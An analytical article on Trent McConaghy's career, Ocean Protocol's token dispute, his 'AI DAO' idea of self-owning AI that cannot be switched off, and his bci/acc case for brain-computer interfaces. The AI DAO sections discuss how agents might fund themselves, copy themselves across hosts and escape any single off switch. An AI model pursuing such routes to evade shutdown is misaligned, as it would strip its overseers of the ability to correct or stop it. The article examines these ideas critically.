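# Trent McConaghy on AI DAOs and bci/acc: self-owning AI and the case for merging with machines

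## From automated circuit design to Ocean Protocol

Trent McConaghy is a Canadian AI engineer and entrepreneur who lives in Berlin. He co-founded Ocean Protocol, a project for trading data and computing power using blockchains. In 2016, he argued that AI programs running on blockchains, which he called AI DAOs, could own property and that nobody would be able to switch them off. Since 2024, he has argued under the name bci/acc that people should respond to superintelligent AI by joining their brains to computers.

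The arguments bear on two questions about advanced AI, namely who controls a program that covers its own costs and what remains for people to do once machines outperform them. McConaghy came to both as a builder. XPRIZE's *Trent McConaghy*, a profile from before Ocean, describes his goal as helping people keep "a role in an increasingly autonomous world", with shared databases and personal control of data as the building blocks. Foresight Institute's later *Trent McConaghy* gives the same goal, but the path to it is now bci/acc.

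### Circuits that engineers could trust

McConaghy started doing AI research at the Canadian Department of Defense in 1997, while still an undergraduate, according to the speaker biography CoinDesk's *Trent McConaghy*. The later dates come from his own account in KuppingerCole's *Trent McConaghy*. In 1998 he began work on ADA, a start-up that explored how human and machine creativity relate, and Synopsys bought it in 2004. That year he began a second company, Solido, and a doctorate at KU Leuven in Belgium, which he finished in 2008. Solido used AI to cope with the small manufacturing differences that threatened to stop chips from shrinking further. It was profitable by 2010, and Siemens bought it in 2017. McConaghy says that most modern chip designs now depend on its software.

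McConaghy's doctoral work dealt with analog circuits, such as amplifiers, which engineers still designed largely by hand. A designer has to choose a topology (which components connect to which) and then a size for every component. Other researchers had already used evolutionary programs to design circuits, starting with random designs, varying and recombining them, and keeping the better ones. The resulting circuits could score well in simulation but look so odd that no engineer would pay to manufacture them.

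MOJITO, which McConaghy developed with Pieter Palmers, Michiel Steyaert and Georges Gielen, restricts the search to parts that engineers already trust. Experts first define a library of standard building blocks, in which larger blocks are made of smaller ones, and rules for where each block may go. An evolutionary search then chooses the blocks and their sizes together and returns a set of designs with different trade-offs between goals such as speed and power use. The library yielded more than 100,000 possible amplifier topologies, all recognizable to a specialist. The search cannot find a circuit that needs a block outside the library.

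CAFFEINE applies the same idea to formulas. Circuit simulators are accurate, but they give an engineer numbers without an explanation. CAFFEINE evolves equations that predict the simulation results, using a grammar, a set of rules for which expressions can appear inside others. Evolved equations otherwise tend to grow into nested functions that nobody can read, so the grammar makes every candidate a weighted sum of fairly simple terms. The engineer receives several equations, ranging from short and rough to long and precise.

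Fast Function Extraction (FFX), which McConaghy published in 2011, drops evolution altogether. Given a table of inputs and one measured output, y, FFX first generates a huge set of candidate terms. These include each input by itself, its powers, its logarithm or absolute value, and "hinge" terms such as max(0, x − t), which stay at zero until x passes a threshold t. The program also multiplies terms in pairs. A hundred inputs with ten terms each produce a thousand single-input terms and almost half a million pairs.

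FFX then looks for a model of the form y ≈ a₀ + a₁B₁ + a₂B₂ + …, where each B is a candidate term and nearly all of the weights a should come out as zero. It does so by choosing the weights that minimize

‖y − Ba‖² + λ₁‖a‖₁ + λ₂‖a‖²

The first part is the squared prediction error. The second penalizes the absolute size of the weights, which drives most of them to exactly zero, and the third penalizes their squared size, which steadies the result when several candidates are near-duplicates. If the penalties are heavy enough, the model has no terms. FFX starts there and lowers the penalties in small steps, so terms enter gradually. Each fit begins from the previous solution, so the whole series of models takes little computing time. FFX can also fit fractions by rearranging y = N/(1 + D) into y = N − yD, where the unknown weights in N and D again enter as a plain sum.

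Finally, the program discards any model if another has a lower error with no more terms, or fewer terms with no larger error. The remaining models form a short list of trade-offs between accuracy and simplicity. McConaghy tested FFX on problems with 13 to 1,468 input variables and reported that it finished in seconds, far faster than evolutionary methods, and produced simpler formulas that predicted as well or better. FFX uses no randomness, so the same data always give the same formulas. But it can only use the terms in its stock, so if the true law contains, say, the logarithm of a sum of two inputs, FFX can only approximate the law.

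*Variation-Aware Design of Custom Integrated Circuits* (2013), which McConaghy wrote with three Solido colleagues, teaches engineers to design chips that work even though manufacturing makes every transistor slightly different. Rare failures cause much of the difficulty, because a chip can contain millions of copies of a memory cell and each copy must almost never fail. The book explains how to find these failures without simulating every random variation.

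### The 2016 case for blockchains in AI

In 2013, with Solido established, McConaghy turned to blockchains. A blockchain is a shared record kept by many computers that no single party can alter or shut down. Marechaux (2019), in *Towards Advanced Artificial Intelligence using Blockchain Technologies*, distinguishes public blockchains, which anyone can join, from permissioned ones, which admit only vetted participants. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs as written and can hold and send money. For example, it might pay a photographer each time somebody licenses a picture. A token is a tradable unit recorded on a blockchain that people use for payment, rewards or voting. A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) keeps its rules and funds in smart contracts. Its members usually hold tokens and use them to vote on how to spend the funds.

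His first blockchain company, ascribe, recorded ownership of digital art so that artists could be paid for it. BigchainDB followed in 2015 and addressed the difficulty of storing large amounts of data on blockchains. The investor Matt Turck, who described BigchainDB as a "scalable blockchain database", noted that blockchains and ordinary distributed databases have few strengths in common.

McConaghy argued for combining blockchains with AI in a 2016 essay, *Blockchains for Artificial Intelligence*. He started from the observation that more data often improves a model more than a better algorithm does. As an example, he used a 2001 experiment in which Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft trained several language programs on increasing amounts of text, up to a billion words. Error fell for all of them, and the ranking of the methods changed as the data grew. Yet companies hoard their data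 because they lose control of it when they share it. A record that no single party controls would let rivals pool data without first agreeing on a middleman to trust.

His second point concerned provenance, the history of where data came from and what happened to it. At each stage, from sensor to training set to finished model, somebody can compute a short digital fingerprint of the file and write it to a blockchain. Anyone who later has the file can recompute the fingerprint and check whether it matches. If a model malfunctions, its owner can trace which data went into it. MOJITO and CAFFEINE reflected the same wish, in another setting, for machine output that people can check. However, a matching fingerprint proves only that nobody has changed the file since it was registered, so a measurement that was false at registration will still match.

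Once people can register data and models, they can also own, license and sell them, and McConaghy expected exchanges for both to emerge. In the abstract of his talk *Blockchains for Artificial Intelligence*, listed on PyVideo, he described applications ranging from audit trails, which he called "mundane yet useful", to AI that owns itself, which he considered almost unreasonable and saw "leading to the first AI millionaires".

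### Ocean Protocol and Predictoor

Ocean Protocol, which he founded with Bruce Pon in 2017, was his attempt to build the exchange. The motive given on its foundation's website is political: a handful of organizations hold both the data and the AI, which endangers a free society.

The owner of a dataset issues "datatokens" for it, and whoever presents a datatoken gets access. According to *AI-Based Crypto Tokens* (Mafrur, 2025), a review of such projects, the data stay off the blockchain, which stores only their description and the access rights. Ocean's own token, OCEAN, was used for payment and for voting in OceanDAO, which gave out grants. Holders could also "stake" OCEAN on a dataset, locking up tokens to signal that they thought the data valuable, and earn rewards if others agreed.

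Data are easy to copy, so a buyer could resell them. Ocean addresses this with "compute-to-data", in which the buyer sends an algorithm to where the data are stored, the algorithm runs there, and only the result comes back. A hospital could let outsiders train a model on patient records without releasing them. But the computation runs on somebody's private machine, and although the blockchain records the payment publicly, it gives the buyer no robust way to verify that the machine did what its operator claims. Mafrur finds this gap in nearly all of these projects.

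Predictoor, which Ocean launched in 2023, avoids that problem by selling forecasts of whether a cryptocurrency's price will rise or fall over the next few minutes or the next hour. Anyone may run a forecasting program and stake OCEAN on its answer. If forecasters have staked 80 tokens on a rise and 20 on a fall, subscribers see a forecast that leans four to one towards a rise. If the price does rise, those who were right split the 20 tokens in proportion to their stakes and also receive a share of the subscription money. Nobody needs to inspect the forecasters' programs, because the forecasts can be checked against the actual price within the hour. Few other AI outputs are so easy to check (diagnoses and translations certainly are not), so success here would be little evidence that a general market for AI models could work.

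There is more evidence of supply on Ocean's network than of demand. Ocean Protocol (2025) counted more than 1.4 million installations, in over 70 countries, of Ocean Nodes, the software with which people offer their computers to the network, but rewards can produce supply without any customers. Mafrur judged transaction volumes at Ocean and its peer SingularityNET to be modest, and pointed out that many of their datasets and services resemble what is available elsewhere, some of it free. A data-labelling contest whose results Ocean Protocol announced in October 2025 drew about 79 contributors and 33,000 labels, a respectable number for a contest but far less than the data AI companies buy. The emphasis has since moved from data to computing power, and in March 2026 Ocean Network (2026) announced the beta version of a market in which people rent out their graphics processors directly to one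 another.

### The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance

In March 2024 Ocean formed the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance with two larger projects, SingularityNET and Fetch.ai, which builds software agents that trade with one another. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that does all tasks far better than humans, but the merger was of the partners' tokens. According to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*, holders of OCEAN could choose to exchange each token for 0.433226 of Fetch.ai's token, FET. On 9 October 2025 the Ocean Protocol Foundation left the Alliance, saying it wanted independent funding and its own token economy.

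The dispute that followed is about a reserve of OCEAN tokens. In May 2023, according to ASI Alliance's *To the ASI & Ocean Communities*, Ocean created 719.1 million tokens, 51 percent of the supply, "for community incentives". It placed them in a multisig, a wallet from which tokens can move only when several keyholders sign. The foundation then gave up control of the token contract, the program that can create new OCEAN. After that, no one could issue more tokens, but the keyholders could still move those already in the wallet. In June 2025, OceanDAO's assets passed to a new Cayman Islands entity, Ocean Expeditions, whose sole director, according to Ocean, is Pon. On 1 July, 661 million OCEAN were converted into about 286 million FET, which matches the fixed rate.

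Both sides accept that much, but they dispute what happened to the FET and whether anyone had the right to sell it. Bubblemaps, a firm that traces blockchain transactions, found that nearly 270 million FET, worth about $120 million, had gone to the exchange Binance or to a private trading firm by 14 October, Unchained reported. Tokens sent to an exchange have not necessarily been sold, and the ASI Alliance cites a post in which Ocean put the money raised at about $22.4 million. Fetch.ai's chief executive, Humayun Sheikh, accused Ocean of misconduct and offered $250,000 to anyone who could identify the wallet's keyholders.

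On 4 November 2025, Fetch.ai and three token holders filed a class action in New York. CryptoSlate's *Crypto's flagship AI project fractures* lists the defendants as the foundation, Ocean Expeditions, OceanDAO, Pon, McConaghy and a third co-founder, Christina Pon. The plaintiffs allege fraud and breach of contract, among other things. They say Ocean led people to believe that smart contracts would pay out the reserve as rewards, but that a small group actually controlled it, sold roughly 263 million FET and pushed the price down. Neither CryptoSlate nor the ASI Alliance attributes any particular transfer to McConaghy himself.

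The foundation denies wrongdoing. Its central argument, as reported in *Ocean Protocol Denies Token Theft Allegations as ASI Alliance Rift Deepens* (Okoth, 2025), is that neither OceanDAO nor Ocean Expeditions ever signed the merger agreement, so neither owes the Alliance anything. The foundation also says that Fetch.ai is in default because it has yet to pay 110.9 million FET into the fund OCEAN holders draw on when they convert. In October, Ocean said it had offered to publish an adjudicator's confidential findings in the dispute and that Sheikh had refused.

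The signature argument may well hold in contract law, but it does less to answer the complaint about control. The ASI Alliance asked which vote of token holders had authorized the conversion and how the keyholders were chosen. An organization that runs by its own published rules should be able to answer both questions from its records. If OceanDAO cannot, it was a DAO mainly in name, at least by the time the tokens moved. This matters beyond the lawsuit because McConaghy's argument about AI DAOs assumes organizations that run without anyone in charge.

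No court had tested any of these claims as of the last reported step in the suit. Ruscoe (2026), in *$100M AI Token Dump Suit Can't Be Heard In NY, Founders Say*, reports that on 25 February 2026 the defendants argued that a Manhattan court has no jurisdiction over founders based in Romania and Germany, or over the decentralized organization. The case is before Judge Dale Ho. Law360's running file on the suit, *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al* (2025), showed no later coverage as of May 2026, and the case's status at the end of the year is uncertain.

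## AI DAOs: programs that own property and cannot be switched off

In 2016 the best-known DAO was The DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain that held about $150 million and let its token holders vote on which projects to fund. In a 2014 passage quoted by the investment firm Variant, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin defined a DAO as an entity that exists by itself on the internet but "heavily relies on hiring individuals" for tasks that software cannot do. McConaghy's 2016 essay *AI DAOs, and Three Paths to Get There* proposed giving those tasks to AI.

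McConaghy used "AI DAO" to mean either a DAO that uses AI or an AI that runs on a decentralized network. He expected the combination to matter far more than either part, because AI programs had no money of their own and DAOs could not make decisions without people.

### Three designs and three paths

The essay's three designs differ in where the AI is placed. With AI at the edges, the smart contract stays the same, but AI programs vote in it instead of people. A holder of The DAO's tokens could start with a bot that votes yes to everything, then try one that votes at random. A slightly better bot would multiply facts about each proposal by weights, add up the results and vote yes if the total passed a threshold. A neural network could later replace it. McConaghy thought such bots would help with the problem of busy token holders who never vote. He imagined all token holders using them at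 once, which would put "$150M under management by AI, that you can't turn off".

Low voter turnout is still a problem in DAOs. In *Slaying the Dragon*, Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025) cite an average of about 6.3 percent, compared with 70 to 80 percent in ordinary corporations. They also worry that human members will have little control left if bots do most of the voting.

With AI at the centre, the AI runs the contract itself, for instance by investing the organization's money. A swarm consists of many simple agents whose combined behaviour can be complex, as in an ant colony. Aragon's *The Future of DAOs is Powered by AI*, a guide from a maker of DAO software, adopts all three designs and quotes McConaghy repeatedly, so his influence on it is plain. In Aragon's version of the central design, the AI may trade only up to a set amount, and anything larger goes to a vote.

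The three paths differ in what a builder starts with. A builder can add AI to an existing DAO, as in the voting example, or give an existing AI program a DAO's wallet and rules. The third path starts with software as a service, a program that customers rent over the internet. Such a business already collects payments automatically, so its owner could automate the other decisions and move the whole business to a decentralized network.

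### ArtDAO and Botto

McConaghy's main example was ArtDAO, a program that makes and sells pictures. It works in a loop:

1. An art engine, such as an evolutionary program or a neural network, generates an image.
2. The program registers the image on a blockchain with a time stamp, using McConaghy's start-up ascribe.
3. It creates a number of editions, as a printmaker would.
4. It offers the editions on an online marketplace.
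5. A buyer pays in ether, Ethereum's currency. The money goes to ArtDAO's own wallet, and the buyer receives the right to display and resell the edition.
6. The program starts again, now with more money.

No step needs an employee and no owner takes the profits, so ArtDAO can spend everything it earns on making more art. McConaghy predicted "the first AI billionaire". He knew the law would not let the program hold a copyright, and he wondered how a government would tax a business that keeps all its proceeds and pays nobody. The essay also describes a variant in which people bet on which art engine would earn the most over two months. ArtDAO adopts the engine the bettors favour and pays outsiders to run it.

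The project closest to ArtDAO is Botto, which the German artist Mario Klingemann launched in 2021. *Botto* (Klingemann, Hudson and Epstein, 2022) describes the project's weekly cycle at the time. A program strung together random words and sentences, and image models turned these into 4,000 pictures. A "taste" model, trained on earlier votes, picked out 350. Holders of Botto's token voted on those, and the winner went to auction as an NFT, a token that stands for one particular item. The first 42 works sold for more than 770 ether, worth about $2.47 million at the time. Botto's website now lists over 100 works and 1,600 ether. Klingemann told Fortune (2025) that by selling images Botto "makes money that keeps it alive", and some of the proceeds do pay for servers.

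But Botto rewards its voters out of the sales, whereas ArtDAO would keep the money, and people are involved in nearly everything except making the images. Their votes train the models. A core team leads the DAO, and Sleek's *Inside the BottoDAO* describes Klingemann as the project's artistic and ethical guardian. The Art Newspaper (2025) calls Botto "semi-autonomous", and Klingemann and colleagues warn that talk of a machine artist can hide the "large human role". Collectors will evidently pay for a machine's pictures, at least when a community of thousands has chosen them, but it is unknown whether they would buy from a program that runs without people.

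Botto was still running in June 2026, when *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback* (Weiss, 2026) reported that many investors and founders had soured on DAOs. Botto's likeness to ArtDAO seems to be a coincidence. Its website traces the idea to Klingemann's experiments in 2006 and his 2018 white paper, and the 2022 paper cites a similar project by the artist Gene Kogan but nothing by McConaghy.

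### Is there really no off switch?

McConaghy pointed out that an AI agent in the video game Minecraft can get rich only inside the game. An AI DAO would have real money and the means to earn more, and people might be unable to control it once it was running. The danger comes mostly from this possible loss of control, because people can take the money away from a program they can switch off.

McConaghy was largely right that plain smart contracts cannot be switched off. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), not even a contract's author can recall it after deployment, and stopping The DAO took a contested "hard fork" of all of Ethereum. An attacker had found a flaw in The DAO's code and was draining its funds. The people who ran Ethereum's computers had to agree on a new version of the shared record in which the investors got their money back. Some refused and carried on with the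 old version, but the fork succeeded within weeks. It shut down the same fund that McConaghy had imagined being managed by an AI and impossible to turn off.

An AI DAO should be easier to stop than a plain smart contract, because its AI has to run outside the blockchain. Ethereum charges for every step of computation, so McConaghy suggested running ArtDAO's image generation on Amazon's cloud or on Golem, a network of rented computers. If the host cuts off the art engine, the contract survives but has nothing new to sell. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) separates two meanings of autonomy that people often confuse here. An AI agent is autonomous in that it acts on what it perceives and learns, while a contract is autonomous in that outsiders cannot easily tamper with it or shut it down. Giving the agent a wallet does not make it as hard to stop as the contract,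 because an administrator can still turn off its servers.

Newer systems come closer to AI that owns property and cannot be switched off. An agent can now rent computing through a contract and keep its keys in sealed hardware, where even the person who deployed it cannot read them. But someone still operates that hardware, and Allen and colleagues note that the operator can interrupt a program and return it to an earlier state. Many contracts also have upgrade keys that let the developers replace the code, and the Ocean dispute shows how much a few keyholders can do. *A solarpunk future from today's AI, blockchain, and brain technologies*, a later set of slides by McConaghy, allows for such control by calling every contract sovereign "if no governance".

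Then there are the bills. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write the condition for an agent that pays its own way as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

where E[R] is the revenue it can expect over some period. The costs are for running the AI model, using outside software, renting servers, paying blockchain fees and repeating failed work. An agent that falls short for long enough stops without anyone switching it off, although anybody who sends it money can revive it. Exchanges matter here if a supplier wants dollars, and so do customers, who can simply stop buying. Qu and colleagues found little evidence in April 2026 that agents could support themselves for long. In one case they cite, an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a 2025 benchmark in which a leading agent completed 2.5 percent of freelance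 projects, but agents have improved so much since then that the figure says little about today's.

If an agent could earn enough to run copies of itself with several hosts, no single host could shut it down. Qu and colleagues expect such agents in the near term. Stopping one would take cooperation between hosts, exchanges and payment services, much as stopping The DAO took cooperation among Ethereum's users. "No off switch" is therefore too strong, but "no single off switch" may soon be accurate, and people who need to act together can be slow. (McConaghy's more recent claim that nobody could unplug a superintelligence is a separate argument, since it rests on the AI's intelligence and would apply without any blockchain.)

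### Can blockchains go rogue?

A program that nobody can stop is more worrying because its designers cannot be sure of giving it the right goal. McConaghy explains why in *Can Blockchains Go Rogue?*, an essay that the Polish technology conference Infoshare republished. He begins with his own work on circuit design. His software produced a circuit with loose wires, so he added a rule that every node must have more than one connection. The next circuit had a current a hundred times too large, so he added another rule. After a dozen or so rounds, he gave up listing everything he did not want and found a way to build his intentions into the search.

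The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "paperclip maximizer" is the same problem on a larger scale. Somebody tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible and forgets to add that it must not destroy humanity. McConaghy argues that even a stupid AI could do this with enough resources, and that people could switch it off only if it were centralized.

He then applies this to Bitcoin. The network pays new coins to the "miner" who first solves a computational puzzle. Miners can improve their odds by adding machines, which makes the network harder to attack but uses more electricity. McConaghy treats the reward as an objective function, the quantity an optimizer tries to maximize. On his reading, Bitcoin maximizes security by maximizing computing power, and so also maximizes electricity use. He adds that its electricity use was on track to overtake that of the United States by July 2019.

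Bitcoin's electricity use came nowhere near McConaghy's forecast. Cambridge Judge Business School (2019) put it at about 50 terawatt-hours a year, while the United States uses roughly 4,000. Idle devices left switched on in US homes wasted more than four times as much as Bitcoin used. The Congressional Research Service's *Bitcoin, Blockchain, and the Energy Sector* gives estimates for 2018 of 2,500 to 7,670 megawatts, the highest of which is under 1 percent of US generating capacity. McConaghy probably took his forecast from the press. According to the IEA's *Bitcoin energy use*, prominent articles in 2017 predicted that Bitcoin would match the United States' consumption in 2019 and use all of the world's energy by 2020.

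Those forecasts extrapolated a trend without accounting for what miners can afford. *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain* (Budish, 2018) starts from a zero-profit condition, in which miners keep joining until their total spending about equals the value of the rewards. In 2019 the network paid 12.5 bitcoins roughly every ten minutes, or about 657,000 a year. If miners had spent all of that on electricity at five cents per kilowatt-hour, they would have needed a price of about $300,000 per bitcoin to cover the $200 billion cost of 4,000 terawatt-hours. The price that July was around $10,000.

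So the objective comes with a budget, unlike a paperclip maximizer's. McConaghy's forecast was bad, but his underlying complaint still holds, because the reward doesn't depend on how mining's electricity use affects everyone else, and no one person can change it, though a large enough group can. In September 2022 Ethereum's developers and users replaced mining with a system based on deposits and cut the network's electricity use by more than 99 percent.

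McConaghy's remedy is token engineering, which means designing token rewards with stated objectives, constraints and tests, as engineers do. This would catch some errors before launch. His circuit story suggests it will miss others, since he discovered each missing rule only when the program produced a bad circuit. He could then run the program again, but a live blockchain is harder to correct because people have money in it, and some of them will profit from the mistake and vote to keep it.

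### Nature 2.0 and the self-owning forest

Nature 2.0 is McConaghy's hopeful version of the AI DAO, though in the extracts on P2P Foundation's *Nature 2.0* he also calls AI DAOs a "double-edged sword". A self-driving car that owned itself would collect fares, pay for its fuel and repairs, and send the profit to a fund that gives everyone an equal basic income. He credits this idea to JP Doomernik and extends it to trucks, roads and power grids. He reasons that such a car should make a healthy profit because it has no people to feed. But the zero-profit condition applies to taxis as well as to miners. If anyone can launch another self-owning car, fares will fall until little profit is left for the fund, though passengers would benefit from cheap rides.

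Rivers and forests would reach the same position in the opposite order, gaining legal rights first and software later. McConaghy noted that Colombia's Supreme Court had recognized rights for the Amazon and that New Zealand had granted rights to a major river. AI could then make an ecosystem's decisions and a blockchain wallet could hold its money, making it less dependent on human guardians. Voters in Toledo, Ohio, passed a bill of rights for Lake Erie in 2019, which McConaghy mistakenly attributed to the state. A federal judge struck it down the following year.

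A community named Nature 2.0 after his essay quotes his description of the idea and works towards "ownerless" ecosystems. The best-known self-owning forest, terra0, is older. CLOT Magazine's *terra0 enabling the forest to become an autonomous economic agent* traces it to a Berlin art school in 2015 and 2016. terra0's white paper, *Can an augmented forest own and utilise itself?* (2016), describes smart contracts that sell licences to cut down trees, save the income until the forest can buy itself, and then buy more land. A 2017 web page, listed in a Carnegie Museum of Art bibliography (2023), used McConaghy's vocabulary for the project, calling it an "AI DAO Forest".

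Someone has to decide how much of a forest's timber to sell, weighing income against birds and old trees, and write that decision into the software. At terra0 the artists did this, and they stressed to the Institute of Network Cultures' *Terra0* (2016) that theirs was an art project, not a conservation scheme. Their program would sell no more wood than the forest could sustain, but it would also keep buying land, which is the sort of open-ended objective that McConaghy warned about in Bitcoin. The essay extracts do not explain who would notice if such a goal turned out badly, or who could change it.

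The artists' current project, near Berlin, instead keeps the forest out of the market, as Peaster (2025) describes in *The New Autonomous Forest Experiment on Ethereum*. A German non-profit association owns the land. People who buy an NFT of a plot and lock it up can vote in a council, and the association must carry out the council's decisions if they are lawful and fit its mission. People set the goals and can correct them, though a few may hold most of the power. Balietti and colleagues cite a study of 342 DAOs in which voters who each held more than 5 percent of the vote on a proposal controlled 76.2 percent of the voting power.

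If a group can change the goals of any self-owning system, that group controls the system, whatever the blockchain records about ownership. If nobody can change them, the first designers' mistakes are permanent. Werbach (2020) writes that immutability "inevitably creates the possibility of catastrophe".

### What the law allows, and whether AIs should own things

Arthur Hayes, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, went further than McConaghy in the 2023 BitMEX essay *Moai*. He argued that an AI that has copied itself to computers in many countries cannot be jailed or killed, so it has no reason to obey any state. Investors could not sue it effectively, so they would insist on smart contracts. His example, PoetAI, sells poems and pays 75 percent of its profits to token holders, and it can change these terms only if 95 percent of the token holders agree. If PoetAI breaks the terms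 of a loan, the contract automatically transfers some of its tokens to the lenders.

Hayes assumes that the AI has already spread beyond anyone's reach, which is most of what he needs to show. He also overlooks that a court, though it cannot jail PoetAI, can fine the company that hosts it and the investors who share its profits. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a lawsuit proceed on the theory that large investors in Lido DAO were general partners, who can be personally liable for a business's debts. Hayes told his readers that he was investing based on his thesis. His argument is another that resembles McConaghy's, though he does not mention him.

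Software can now trade on blockchains "without anyone pressing a button", as Cambridge Judge Business School's *Where AI meets blockchain* reports. Most of this software acts on someone's behalf. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) sorts existing systems by how independently they act, and agents that fund themselves are among the rarest. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, notes that AI agents have no legal identity and cannot hold assets. An agent may control a wallet because it has the key, but it cannot sue if someone steals the key. A DAO can register as a limited liability company in Wyoming, which has allowed this since 2021, but the property then belongs to a company with members. Under a 2025 US appeals court ruling, ArtDAO's pictures would need a human author to be copyrighted. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) lists legal responsibility among the problems that blockchains do not solve, and *Giving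 AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) recommends kill switches for agents and their contracts.

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, argues in a February 2026 interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, that letting AIs own property would make them safer. He means future AIs whose goals stay consistent across situations, and he would also let them refuse work. He compares this to Alaska, where property is worth around a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution and take it all, but every owner in the country would then fear being next and would invest less. He argues that AIs that took humans' property would set the same precedent against themselves, since each generation of AIs will one day be obsolete too.

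Daniel Filan, the interviewer, doubted that the comparison would hold once humans produced nothing of value. He argued that AIs could agree to dispossess only those who do no useful work, and that an AI expecting regular upgrades would not worry about becoming one of them. Assadi asked why humans could not be upgraded too.

Even if Assadi's argument is sound, it offers little reassurance about AI DAOs. It applies to AIs that rely on the same laws and markets as people do and would suffer if those broke down. An AI DAO would need customers, but it would hold its money with a cryptographic key, so it would lose much less than a human owner if courts stopped protecting property.

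## Why McConaghy rejects the other answers to superintelligence

Even an AI DAO that wasn't clever could do harm if it had money and nobody could stop it. In his January 2024 essay, *bci/acc: A Pragmatic Path to Compete with Artificial Superintelligence*, McConaghy turned to AI that is far cleverer than people. He proposed responding to it with brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that read signals from the brain, write signals to it, or both. He had first suggested this publicly in 2016, but quietly, because he worried about how wild it sounded.

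McConaghy also makes this argument in several sets of slides and in an interview that The Jim Rutt Show released on 7 February 2024. The host, Jim Rutt, had chaired McConaghy's first company, Analog Design Automation (ADA), according to Rutt's biography at Clearer Thinking, another podcast. McConaghy arrives at BCIs by elimination, going through the other answers to superintelligence and finding fault with nearly all of them. Any alternative that survives his objections therefore weakens the case for bci/acc.

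### Ants and timelines

In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222*, McConaghy estimates that artificial superintelligence is three to ten years away, which means it would arrive between early 2027 and early 2034. Rutt suspects it will take more than ten years, though he knows very smart people who expect human-level AI soon.

AI has improved quickly since then. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) reports that the horizon on its largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. If it kept doubling at that rate, it would reach a working year, about 2,000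 hours, by the autumn of 2028.

That would fall well inside McConaghy's range, but doing a year of programming is not superintelligence, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. Models do worse at open-ended work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. One achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and the other 2 percent. Newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. McConaghy's Bitcoin forecast also shows that extrapolated trends can fail. The early end of his range now looks too early, but 2034 is plausible, and Rutt's estimate looks less safe than it did.

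McConaghy explains the danger by comparing people with ants. People are more than a thousand times smarter than ants, and would ignore ants that asked them to dumb themselves down. An ASI would be in the same position towards people. He doesn't predict that it would be hostile. The chance that it would respect human rights might be 10 percent or 90 percent, and he thinks even 90 percent leaves a serious risk. Rutt added that governments might use such an AI as a weapon before it had any aims of its own.

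The comparison leaves out that ants did not design people. AI companies train their models and can test them, so the outcome also depends on alignment, the work of giving an AI goals that people would endorse. But McConaghy only needs to assume that nobody can guarantee an ASI will respect people, which is hard to dispute.

### Counting chips as people

McConaghy supports his timeline with a count of computing power. "Market forces are driving AI compute up", he writes in the slides *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, and counts 20 petaflops as one person (a petaflop here means 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second). The use of a person as a unit of computing power comes from *A Person of Compute* (geohot, 2023), a blog post in which the programmer George Hotz equated one person with 64 Nvidia A100 chips without explaining why.

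In the interview McConaghy mentioned that Meta was buying 350,000 of Nvidia's newer H100 chips. Each performs roughly one petaflop, so by his measure they make

350,000 ÷ 20 = 17,500 persons.

Meta (2024) was aiming for a total fleet equal to nearly 600,000 H100s by the end of that year, or 30,000 persons.

The result depends heavily on the figure for the brain. Joe Carlsmith, in research for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated how many operations per second would be enough to do what a brain does. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and he assumed each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. That gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals crossing synapses every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to imitate each signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough,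 which is a twentieth of McConaghy's figure. Copying the brain's biology could take far more. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* cites 2008 estimates ranging from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰.

The table below applies Carlsmith's range to Meta's chips and to all the chips in the world. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the 60 or so largest sites, some of them unfinished, have the capacity of about 12 million H100s, or 27 percent of the world's AI computing power. That would put the world total at about 44 million H100s.

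| Operations per second for one brain | "Persons" in Meta's 350,000 H100s | "Persons" in the world's AI chips, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (Carlsmith's low figure) | 35 million | 4.4 billion |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's best guess) | 350,000 | 44 million |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ (McConaghy) | 17,500 | 2.2 million |
| 10¹⁷ (Carlsmith's high figure) | 3,500 | 440,000 |

In the interview, McConaghy compared a single brain with 10 million persons of silicon. By his unit, that would take 200 million H100s, more than four times the world's supply in July 2026. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the supply has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and at that pace it would reach 200 million in late 2027. OpenAI alone went from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.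 That is 85,000 persons by McConaghy's unit, so he was right about where the market was heading.

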